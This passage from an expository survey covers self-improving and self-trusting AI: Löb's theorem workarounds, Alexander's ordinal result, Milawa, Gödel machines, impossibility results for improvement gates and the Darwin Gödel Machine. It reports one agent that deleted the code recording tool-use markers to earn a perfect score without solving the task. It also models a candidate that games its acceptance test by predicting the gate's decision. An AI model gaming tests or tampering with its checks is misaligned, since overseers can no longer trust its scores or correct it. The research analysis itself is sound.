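PA + *n* = PA together with "if PA + (*n* + 1) proves φ, then φ", for every statement φ.

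Exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition, which looks circular because it defines each theory in terms of another that we haven't defined yet. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein.

A well-defined theory can still be inconsistent, and a variant of Gödel's argument shows that the theories in this simple version are inconsistent. Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox" illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It can prove that its successor will make sure of this, so it leaves the job to the successor. The successor and every agent after it reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

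Fallenstein found a version that works, at least if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. Theory number *n* has an axiom stating that if no number up to *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then the next theory is consistent. A computer can check this condition for any particular *n*, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. But none can prove that the condition holds for every *n*, which avoids the paradox. Consistency is enough to ensure that a proof of "the town never floods" is correct, if a finite calculation could confirm any flood that occurred. A theory that wrongly proved that there would never be a flood could then also prove that there was one, and so would be inconsistent.

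This solution is unsatisfying because whether set theory contains a contradiction has nothing to do with dams, and the condition is there only to block an argument that would otherwise work.

Another repair, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same logic but limits how far ahead the guarantee extends. The logic contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the logic proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. Let *G*(κ) mean that the town stays dry for κ days, and suppose that every agent acts only if it can prove that *G*(κ) will follow. Ada can prove that Ben will keep the town dry for κ − 1 days after he takes over. If she can also prove that the town will stay dry on the day of the handover, she has proved *G*(κ), so her rule allows her to build him. Ben can build his successor by the same argument.

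The axiom is harmless because it holds for every value of κ. When κ is 0, it has no content, and each later case relies only on the one before it. We can set κ to a trillion, which should cover the life of any dam, but no agent ever proves that the town will stay dry forever.

### Alexander's ordinal measure

Ada's successors needed weaker logics because they had to be provably trustworthy. Samuel Alexander proved a similar result about idealized machines in general, without assuming that they act only on proofs.

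Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, ranks machines by their knowledge of a special class of computer programs, which he calls intuitive ordinal notations. A program is a notation if everything it prints is also a notation. (More exactly, the notations are the smallest class of programs that fits this rule.) His first examples are very small:

| Program | Rank |
|---|---|
| `End`, which stops without printing anything | 0 |
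| `Print('End')` | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | 2 |
| A loop that prints the three programs above and continues the pattern forever | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | ω + 1 |

`End` qualifies because it prints nothing that could break the rule. The second program qualifies because it prints only `End`, which qualifies, and the same reasoning applies to each later program in the table.

The ranks are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and far larger ones. The rank of a program *p*, written |*p*|, is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of everything it prints. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Even from ω, the first step down leads to a finite number, such as 5 or a billion.

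Writing programs with higher ranks takes some ingenuity. Someone who has written programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3 could continue one at a time, but to reach ω·2 they have to notice the pattern and write a new kind of loop. Alexander argues that this draws on pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalize. Nobody can finish the task, because no program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself and therefore rank higher than itself, which is impossible.

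To rank a machine, Alexander imagines ordering it to spend eternity listing every fact it knows. He assumes it also knows whatever follows logically from those facts, and calls it truthful if everything it knows is true. The rank of a truthful machine *X*, written |*X*|, is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program that *X* knows to be a notation.

### His theorem and its proof

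Alexander's theorem is that if *X* and *Y* are truthful, and *X* knows both *Y*'s code and that *Y* is truthful, then |*X*| > |*Y*|. The proof is short:

1. Imagine ordering *Y* to spend eternity listing the programs it knows to be notations. Because *X* knows *Y*'s code, *X* can write a program *P* that prints the same list. *X* doesn't have to run *P*.
2. *X* knows that *Y* is truthful, so *X* knows that everything on the list really is a notation.
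3. A program that prints only notations is a notation. *X* therefore knows that *P* is one.
4. The rank of *P* is the smallest ordinal greater than every rank on *Y*'s list. This is also the definition of *Y*'s rank, so |*P*| = |*Y*|.
5. *X*'s rank is greater than that of every program it knows to be a notation, including *P*. So |*X*| > |*P*| = |*Y*|.

Suppose each machine in a line builds the next, knowing the new machine's code and that it is truthful. Each machine then has a lower ordinal rank than its builder, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so the line must end. This conclusion doesn't mention ordinals, and in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander notes that it should interest even readers who reject his measure of intelligence. That paper gives the fully rigorous proof. The later paper compares the result to the Knight-Darwin law in biology,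 which says that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation.

One objection is that a machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, which is no weaker. Alexander replies that the machine, like Ada, can't know that its copy is truthful. If it did, the theorem would make its rank greater than the copy's, but the two ranks are the same.

### Certified creation and creation

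In the earlier paper, Alexander treats his theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argues that a machine that designs another will presumably know the new machine's code. If the designer wants the new machine to be highly intelligent, it will also design it not to believe falsehoods, and will therefore know that the new machine is truthful.

The last step doesn't follow, because a builder can want its successor to be truthful without knowing that it is. The theorem limits which successors a builder can certify, not which ones it can create.

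Under Alexander's definitions, a machine can even build one ranked above itself. Suppose *X* is truthful and knows its own code. It can write a program *Q* that prints every program *X* would ever recognize as a notation. Because *X* is truthful, *Q* is a notation, and its rank is |*X*|. *X* can then build a machine *Y* that knows everything *X* knows, plus the fact that *Q* is a notation, and whatever follows from these. *Y* is truthful, and its rank is greater than |*Q*|, so |*Y*| > |*X*|.

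This takes only a few lines of code and no new insight, but *X* can't know that it has worked. If *X* had a single false belief about notations, *Q* might not be a notation, and *Y* would then start out with another false belief. Legg's theorem limits a builder's output by the length of its program, whereas the limit here comes from what the builder knows.

The measure also covers only one kind of mathematical knowledge, and Alexander accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions. He allows that *Y* might be faster than *X* and better at solving practical problems. *X* may rank higher even if *Y* takes a second to find a proof that would take *X* a million years, because the measure sets no time limit. So a successor that *X* can certify may still be much more useful than *X*.

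The theorem also doesn't apply if *X* is only confident that *Y* is truthful. If *X* is 99 percent sure of this, it can be 99 percent sure that *P* is a notation, but it doesn't *know* that *P* is one, so step 3 fails and *Y* may rank higher than *X*. Most trust between people is of this kind. The theorem does still apply if *Y*'s design is chosen at random. If *X* knows that the result will be truthful whichever design comes up, it knows that every design is truthful, so all of them rank below *X*.

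Alexander points out a loophole when several builders share the work. Two machines could each write half of *Y*'s code and keep that half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust *Y*, but neither knows all of its code, so *Y* might outrank them both. It seems odd for progress to depend on secrecy, because if the two machines later showed each other their code, they could deduce more about notations and would rank above *Y*, although *Y* hadn't changed. The loophole is also smaller if a single machine built both builders. If that machine could work out *Y*'s code and knew that *Y* was truthful, *Y* would rank below it.

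Finally, *Y* may learn things after *X* builds it. Alexander answers that at any moment *Y* has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell *X* about them. But this compares *Y* with a better-informed *X* than the one that built it. If *Y* has learned from mathematicians that some program is a notation, it may well outrank the original *X*.

### Checkers that approve better checkers

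Milawa, a program for finding and checking proofs, shows how much a builder can gain while staying within these limits. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) asked how people could trust a powerful theorem prover that is too complicated to check by reading. His answer was a series of eleven proof checkers.

Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps of logic and is simple enough for people to inspect. Each higher level also accepts new kinds of steps, which makes proofs shorter and often quicker to find and check. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of ACL2, a theorem prover strong enough for industrial work.

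Davis proved that each level has a property he called fidelity, meaning that whenever Level *n* accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of the same statement exists. Suppose a higher level can regroup "*A* or (*B* or *C*)" as "(*A* or *B*) or *C*" in one step, while Level 1 needs several. To establish fidelity, we have to show that we can always replace the one step with the several. As Moore explains in *Milawa*, it is enough to prove that the longer proof exists, without writing it out.

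Finding these proofs by hand would have been extremely tedious, so Davis had Level 11 do it:

1. He used Level 11, without trusting it, to find proofs that every level has fidelity.
2. He had a program translate each proof into the language of the level below. This produced a Level 1 proof about Level 2, a Level 2 proof about Level 3, and so on.
3. Level 1 checks the proof about Level 2. If the proof is valid, Level 2 takes over and checks the proof about Level 3, and this continues up to Level 11.

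Davis compares having a prover verify itself directly to asking somebody "Do you ever lie?" Milawa avoids this problem because Level 11 only suggests the proofs. If a bug in Level 11 produced a bad proof about Level 2, Level 1 would reject the proof.

Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because fidelity has the form "if Level *n* proves φ, then Level 1 proves φ", which doesn't imply that φ is true. Ada needed a statement of the form "if *T* proves φ, then φ". No level of Milawa has to show that what Level 1 proves is true, so people have to be convinced of that in some other way, for example by reading the rules of Level 1.

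The discussion accompanying *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a post in an exchange about self-improving AI, explains the trick as a "protected metalevel". A fixed piece of code decides when to replace one checker with the next, and the checkers never have to prove anything about that code. According to the discussion, this might be fine for tools that help programmers, but it would be a problem for an AI acting in the world, which should not be tied to a single architecture.

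### In what sense Level 11 is stronger

Level 1 could in principle prove every statement that Level 11 can, but Level 11 can prove more in a given time. Suppose one step at each level did the work of ten steps at the level below. Then one step at Level 11 would do the work of ten billion at Level 1, and a 1,000-step proof at Level 11 would take ten trillion steps at Level 1. For most purposes, a checker that can't get through a proof in a lifetime can't check it, so in practice the higher levels have capabilities that Level 1 lacks.

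The same extensions don't make the system less sound. A more complicated program normally has more places for mistakes, but each new level of Milawa takes over only after the previous one has checked a proof about it. Users still have to trust Level 1 and everything beneath it.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, verified much of that base with HOL4, another proof assistant. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its kernel follow the logic, and that the system they wrote to run the kernel does so correctly. That system consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code, plus 200 unverified lines that set up its memory. Their final theorem implies that Milawa will never prove that true equals false, however anyone extends it through its kernel. To rely on this, one has to trust HOL4, the model of the processor and the processor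 itself.

### Related work in HOL and Metamath

Sometimes a builder wants to conclude that a statement is true because another system proved it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) made this possible for higher-order logic (HOL), the logic behind HOL4. They built on an existing model of HOL inside HOL. Their method lets a person working in the outer logic show that the inner logic proves a statement, and then use the statement as true.

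The outer logic needs an extra assumption for this. Fallenstein and Kumar reduced it to a standard assumption that very large infinite sets exist. The inner HOL doesn't have the assumption, so the arrangement is a working example of trusting only a weaker logic. They also implemented model polymorphism, a method related to the one with κ.

Mario Carneiro encountered the same limit while working on compilers. His *Bootstrapping Compiler-Verifiers* (2018), which he shared with users of the proof language Metamath, describes a program that takes a specification, a proposed program, and a proof in some theory *T* that the proposed program meets the specification. As in proof-carrying code, this compiler-verifier compiles the proposed program only if the proof is valid.

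Carneiro wanted such a program to be able to produce its own replacement. The natural specification for the replacement is that it outputs only programs that meet their specifications. But the replacement relies on proofs in *T*, so showing that it meets this specification would require *T* to prove that its own theorems are true, and therefore that *T* is consistent.

Carneiro's solution is a "relative" compiler-verifier, which guarantees only that the theory *T* *proves* that each output meets its specification. The user chooses *T* and must decide whether to believe what it proves. Such a program can approve another of the same kind, although Carneiro's argument about the replacement also assumes that *T* is consistent.

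These systems all leave the choice of axioms to people. An AI that tried to improve its own mathematics would eventually have to consider new axioms, and no proof from the old ones could show that the new ones were true. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* proposes keeping something close to formal proof for the parts of an AI where a mistake would be catastrophic. For questions like the choice of axioms, it considers whether we could trust an AI the way we trust a good team of researchers.

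The post sketches a plan in which an AI makes ten or twenty improvements to itself, each raising its efficiency by about 30 percent, until it is roughly 14 to 190 times as efficient. Each version would watch the next for bad reasoning or an intention to deceive, and shut it down if it found either. The plan assumes that people understand the first version's design, and the post raises the concern that the AI might still reason badly in situations too unusual to test. Nobody can measure how often such a plan would succeed, because an intelligence explosion can't be repeated many times.

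### Probabilistic trust

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is always right. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, before calculating the trillionth decimal digit of π, it might assign a 10 percent probability to the digit being 7.

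The method works like a betting market. Each statement has a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the ticket's price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. Simple programs called traders buy and sell tickets. Each day the algorithm sets prices that the traders it has considered so far can't exploit, and it considers more traders over time. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

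This gives the algorithm a form of trust in its later self. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents today, but today's prices imply that it will probably cost 90 cents next month. A trader could buy it now and sell it later. If such opportunities kept coming up, the trader would make unlimited profits, which the theorem rules out. So in the long run, the algorithm assigns a probability of about 90 percent or more to a statement *given* that it will later consider the statement at least 90 percent likely.

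That is a probabilistic version of "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it because the trust is never complete. The algorithm can be wrong about any particular statement, and the probability it assigns to its own axioms being consistent stays below 100 percent forever.

The later version is stronger because it has had longer to calculate, but it is still the same algorithm. The result doesn't cover a successor with a new design. It also holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how long convergence takes. The algorithm is far too slow to use.

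If a successor will act on its beliefs, its builder also needs to trust its choices. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents that act on probabilities keep their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents, and they sketch some of the positive results he didn't provide. Their agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If such an agent expects its later self to choose as well as possible by its present standards, it has no reason to replace that later self.

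An ordinary agent doesn't always expect this. Suppose someone will rescue a driver stranded in the desert only if the driver is going to pay afterward. Once safe, a driver who decides afresh has no reason to pay, so the stranded driver would want to change how they will decide later. Demski and colleagues study versions of *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance what to do after every possible observation and then sticks to that plan.

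Their results make strong assumptions about what the agent knows. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes an assumption about how well the agent can anticipate which of its future choices will be best. If this expectation is off by at most ε, so is the final result. For example, if ε is 0.01 on the agent's scale of value, no change to itself should look more than 0.01 better than leaving itself alone.

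The error doesn't grow within a single decision, but that doesn't guarantee tiling. The agent might still prefer a slightly harmful change, and it could make many such changes over time. The obstacle disappears only if ε shrinks toward zero as the agent learns, for every change the agent might make to itself. Some of those changes would alter what the agent later observes, so it may have little experience of the situations where it most needs to be right.

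## Accepting only improvements that are proved, or only tested

A system that keeps changing itself needs a gate, a procedure for deciding whether to adopt each proposed change. A gate that is reliable enough for one change can be far too unreliable for a long series. If each adopted change has an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm, the chance that 100 changes are all harmless is only about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a risk of about one in 10,000 per change. For 10,000 changes, the risk per change would have to be about one in a million.

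Over time, harmful changes also tend to make up a larger share of those that pass an imperfect check, because easy improvements run out and good proposals become rarer.

These figures assume that nobody finds a harmful change later and reverses it. Keeping the old versions makes a reversal possible, unless the change has damaged the gate or the tests that would have exposed it.

### The Gödel machine

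The strictest rule is to accept a change only if there is a proof that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that follows this rule and can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as controlling a robot, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which describe:

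- how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the machine's initial code;
- what its designers know about its surroundings, including any probabilities;
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability;
- its utility *u*, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, with the cost of computing time taken into account.

The proof searcher writes a program that would change some or all of the machine's code, then tries to prove that

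*u*(run the new program now) > *u*(carry on as before).

If it succeeds, the machine runs the new program.

"Carry on as before" includes everything the machine might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. If waiting for that rewrite were worth more than making the current change, the inequality would be false. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's "global optimality" theorem, which states that making an approved change is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. He also described a weaker version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine accepts any change it can prove won't make things worse.

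In this theorem, a change is "optimal" compared with what this particular machine would achieve by waiting, not with the best program anyone could write. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, so they are part of the trusted base. For example, if an axiom gives a robot's battery life as ten hours when it is actually two, the machine could prove that a rewrite is beneficial, adopt it, and leave the robot stranded.

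### Why nobody has built a practical one

The search for proofs is extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability under a fixed rule. If the right program needs *s* steps and has probability *P*, the search can take about *s*/*P* steps. For a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 possibilities, 1/*P* is about 10<sup>34</sup>. Schmidhuber proved that the search has the best possible order of complexity. This holds because 1/*P* doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but a constant factor of 10<sup>34</sup> makes the search hopeless in practice. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was worthwhile.

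Some of these proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to make. The benefit of a change to an AI system is usually harder to prove. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that giving a coding agent an extra tool may help it or confuse it, depending on the task and how the agent's language model was trained. They consider proving that such a change is beneficial impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

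Schmidhuber notes that a proof about one rewrite automatically covers the later rewrites it leads to. This makes the guarantee stronger but harder to obtain, because the machine has to reason about actions it will take based on proofs it has not yet found, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such reasoning.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the systems people have built with those agents mostly use tests instead of the proofs Schmidhuber wanted.

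### A candidate that is good only if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines what any automatic gate can guarantee, whether it uses proofs, tests or another AI model. The paper treats AI systems as programs and gives each program *p* a true score *J*(*p*), which may be impossible to compute. The gate *V* takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and always stops and either accepts or rejects *q*. It is sound if it accepts *q* only when *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), and complete if it accepts *q* whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).

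In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let *p* be a program that prints 0. Now write a candidate *q* that does the following:

1. It runs the gate to find out whether *V* accepts *q* as a replacement for *p*.
2. If *V* accepts *q*, it prints 0.
3. If *V* rejects *q*, it prints 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no better than *p*, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own text in this way. So no gate that always stops can be both sound and complete for every possible candidate.

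The same argument applies to any score that depends only on a program's behavior, as long as one possible program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate. This candidate is also a simple model of how an AI could exploit a test, because an AI that can predict the gate's decision can make its behavior depend on that decision.

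The problem remains if, instead of judging every candidate, a program only has to search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any, even if it can read the code that produces the list. Suppose the list consists of a candidate *q* followed by endless copies of *p*, and *q* prints 0 if the search program chooses it and 1 otherwise. If the search program chooses *q*, it has chosen a program that is no better than *p*. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

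Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. Another program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the more probable answer, and so be the kind of gate the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to build the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate by observing what it accepts. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person.

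Moser and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results. The results don't rule out successful self-improvement, or a useful gate for a restricted kind of system. Like a proof checker, a sound gate can be useful without being complete.

### What a gate that requires proof will miss

A gate is sound if it accepts a candidate only with a valid proof that the candidate is better, provided the proof system proves only true statements. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

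A program could list every pair (*p*, *q*) that the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs in order. But no program can list every pair in which *q* really is better, because confirming that *p* scores 0 may require establishing that *p* never stops, and no program can list all the programs that never stop. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, adding them to the first list would give a complete list of improvements, which is impossible. So the gate must miss infinitely many.

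For example, let *p* be the earlier program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, modified to print 1 if it finds one. Let *q* be a program that just prints 1. If no such number exists, *p* runs forever and *q* is better. But a gate that requires proof can't accept *q* until somebody proves that no such number exists, which nobody has done.

Schmidhuber's weaker version would accept *q* immediately, because *q* has the highest possible score and so can't be worse than *p*. In this simple case, we can confirm *q*'s score by running it. Running a program isn't enough if a high score means that the program never does something, such as revealing a password, because no finite run can show that it never will.

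### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

In practice, engineers limit how long a test can run and how many candidates they try. Moser and colleagues show that these limits restore both guarantees, but only for the score that the test measures. Suppose the gate runs each of *B* candidates for at most *T* steps and accepts one if it scores higher than the current program within that time. The gate always stops, never accepts a candidate with a lower measured score, and finds an improvement in that score if one of the *B* candidates offers it.

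The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because it runs out of time and scores 0. It would have to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than *T* steps because it runs other programs for up to *T* steps each.

But the measured score and the true score can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 2*k* tasks, the true score is the number of tasks a program eventually gets right, and the measured score counts only those it gets right within the time limit. The original program gets every task right, but always just after the limit. In each round, the new version gets one more task right quickly and gets another one wrong. With *k* = 3, the sequence looks like this:

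| Accepted changes | Right within the limit | Right, but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the measured score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. This happens even though every decision is correct by the gate's measure and nobody is trying to deceive it.

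Whether this is a loss depends on why there is a time limit. For a program that steers a car, a correct answer that comes too late is useless, so the measured score might be the true one. If the limit exists only to save resources during testing, the loss is real. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a much longer limit, which would reveal late answers and any loss of them. They don't say how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing changes adapts to the schedule of these retests.

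### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaced the proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it (its scaffold). The scaffold contains the prompts, the tools for editing files and running commands, and the order in which the agent does things. The language model itself never changes. The system then repeats four steps:

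1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reviews records of its performance on the tests, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes a new version of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and in the main experiment the most promising agents attempted 200.
4. The archive keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

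The last step makes this gate unusually permissive. It keeps harmful changes as well as good ones, and relies on later selection to favor the good ones. This was useful because two agents in the line leading to the best one scored worse than their parents, and a gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, a bad change made later progress harder.

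The main experiment produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested whether the improvements carried over to other language models and from one benchmark to the other.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
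| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Many of the changes were sensible engineering, such as replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, or trying several solutions and choosing the best. The gains on other models and benchmarks are good evidence that the agents didn't merely learn the peculiarities of one test, though the last row shows that some improvements carried over poorly.

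In another comparison, the original agent wrote all the new versions, so improvements to the agents didn't affect how well the system could make further changes. Progress slowed much sooner. This supports the idea that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, though they still used the same language model and couldn't change the selection procedure.

### How far to trust the scores

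The highest score among many tested agents tends to exaggerate the winner's ability, because it is often partly due to luck. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during development, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the improvement was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. Suppose two agents each solve about half of all tasks, and each attempts a different random sample of *n* tasks. The typical difference between their scores due to chance is √(0.5/*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 200 tasks. Each agent would have to attempt 20,000 tasks for a real difference of one point to be twice the typical chance difference. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce this number, but testing still requires more tasks as the improvements get smaller.

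An agent can also interfere with the measurement. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the method to stop agents from claiming that they had run tests when they hadn't. Real tool use left special markers in the agent's records, which a scoring function used to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. It removed the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions told it to leave the markers alone. The score alone would have suggested a complete success, but people could find out what had happened because the archive recorded every change.

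A few tests can guarantee correct behavior on every input if the builder knows enough about the possible programs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose we know that a rule selects some, all or none of the last three binary digits of a whole number, and returns 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are only eight such rules. Testing the numbers 1, 2 and 4 checks each digit separately, so the results determine what the rule does for every whole number. Testing 3, 5 and 6 isn't enough, because the result for 6 always follows from the other two, which leaves two different rules that fit the results.

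The guarantee comes from knowing that only eight rules are possible. Lu proves that no program can always work out a sufficient set of tests from the code of the possible programs, even if there are only two possible programs and both always stop. In one set of Lu's simulations, learners that stopped testing when their predictions had settled still had an error rate above 2 percent in 193 of 600 trials.

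### Later self-modifying agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving agents. Researchers at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, questioned this in 2025 with their Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how they found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. An agent with a slightly lower score might have more capable descendants. Similarly, an untidy program with a flexible design might be easier to extend than a polished one.

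Their system therefore estimates an agent's value from its whole family of descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. The KAUST group proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so nobody knows it, and the result doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

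*Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure that turns their test results into instructions for the next change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote this procedure and the agents couldn't alter it. Hyperagents can also work on tasks other than programming. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this approach with gains in several fields. The approach also makes it more important to keep the tests where agents can't edit them, given what happened to the markers.

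Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how far such systems can go while the language model stays the same. If quality can't rise above some ceiling *B*, and each round *t* adds a gain η<sub>*t*</sub> to a starting quality *V*<sub>0</sub>, then

η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + η<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ *B* − *V*<sub>0</sub>.

The gains must therefore shrink toward zero if the process continues indefinitely. An agent that starts at 20 percent on a benchmark can gain 10 percentage points at most eight times. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can make, but that the model still sets an upper limit. Inspectors who look for new risks only after a company retrains its model could therefore miss large gains from changes to the scaffold.

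The inequality is true, but we can infer little from it about ability in general. Every benchmark has a maximum score, so gains on it must eventually shrink even if the agent keeps getting better at other things. The evidence is also inconclusive, because the amount of code changed fell steadily from one revision to the next in 401 sessions of programming with AI, and also in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, adding new capabilities to the scaffold one at a time while keeping the model fixed, but they have not carried it out.

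### Whether each gain needs a doubling of resources

The 2010 essay based its doubling rule on rockets, brains and the time people spend writing software, as well as on chess programs.

Some readers objected that the chess example depends on how we measure strength. A given lead in rating points means the same chance of winning at any level, so the rating scale already turns repeated multiplication into equal steps. Another reader pointed out that a better method can make a doubling rule irrelevant. In 1977 one of the inventors of RSA encryption estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, using much better algorithms and faster computers.

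In the discussion, the essay's author stated the claim more precisely, saying that capability plotted against resources gives a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis is a doubling. The author accepted that progress can help produce more progress, as when computers help people design better computers, but expected this to produce steady exponential growth rather than ever shorter doubling times.

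That conclusion depends on the slope of the line. Suppose the efficiency of AI software is proportional to *E*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *E* is the total research effort so far and *r* is the slope. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, so their daily research effort is proportional to the software's efficiency. Each doubling of *E* then takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the last. If *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, as the author expected. If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and if *r* = 0.8, it takes 15 percent more time. All three slopes are compatible with a rule that every gain needs a doubling of total effort.

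Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to determine which case is closest to reality. It estimates that the computing power needed to train or run a language model of a given ability has been halving about every six months. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which corresponds to *r* above 1. But researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, which may explain some of the progress, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. Forethought identifies long training runs and limited computing power for experiments as obstacles, though it thinks AI researchers could find ways around them.

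### The cost of finding, proving and checking

The reader who asked in 2010 whether verification would require still more resources was combining the resources needed for three different tasks: finding an improvement, proving that it is an improvement, and checking the proof.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) shows how misleading it can be to count only the steps in a search. In Wang's model, each program generates a possible replacement at random, with its own probabilities. The system keeps the replacement if it has a better score, meaning that it should need fewer further steps to reach the best program. In simulations with up to about a million programs, the average number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the number of programs added a roughly constant number of steps. But the search was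 this quick only because Wang had calculated all the scores beforehand, which took longer than examining every program to find the best one.

Finding a proof can take much more work than finding the improvement, just as proving seL4 correct took far more work than writing it. There is also no general way to calculate a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. If there were, a program could try every proof up to that length and decide whether the statement was provable, which is impossible in general. A builder that has searched for a year without success therefore often can't tell whether no proof exists or the proof is just hard to find.

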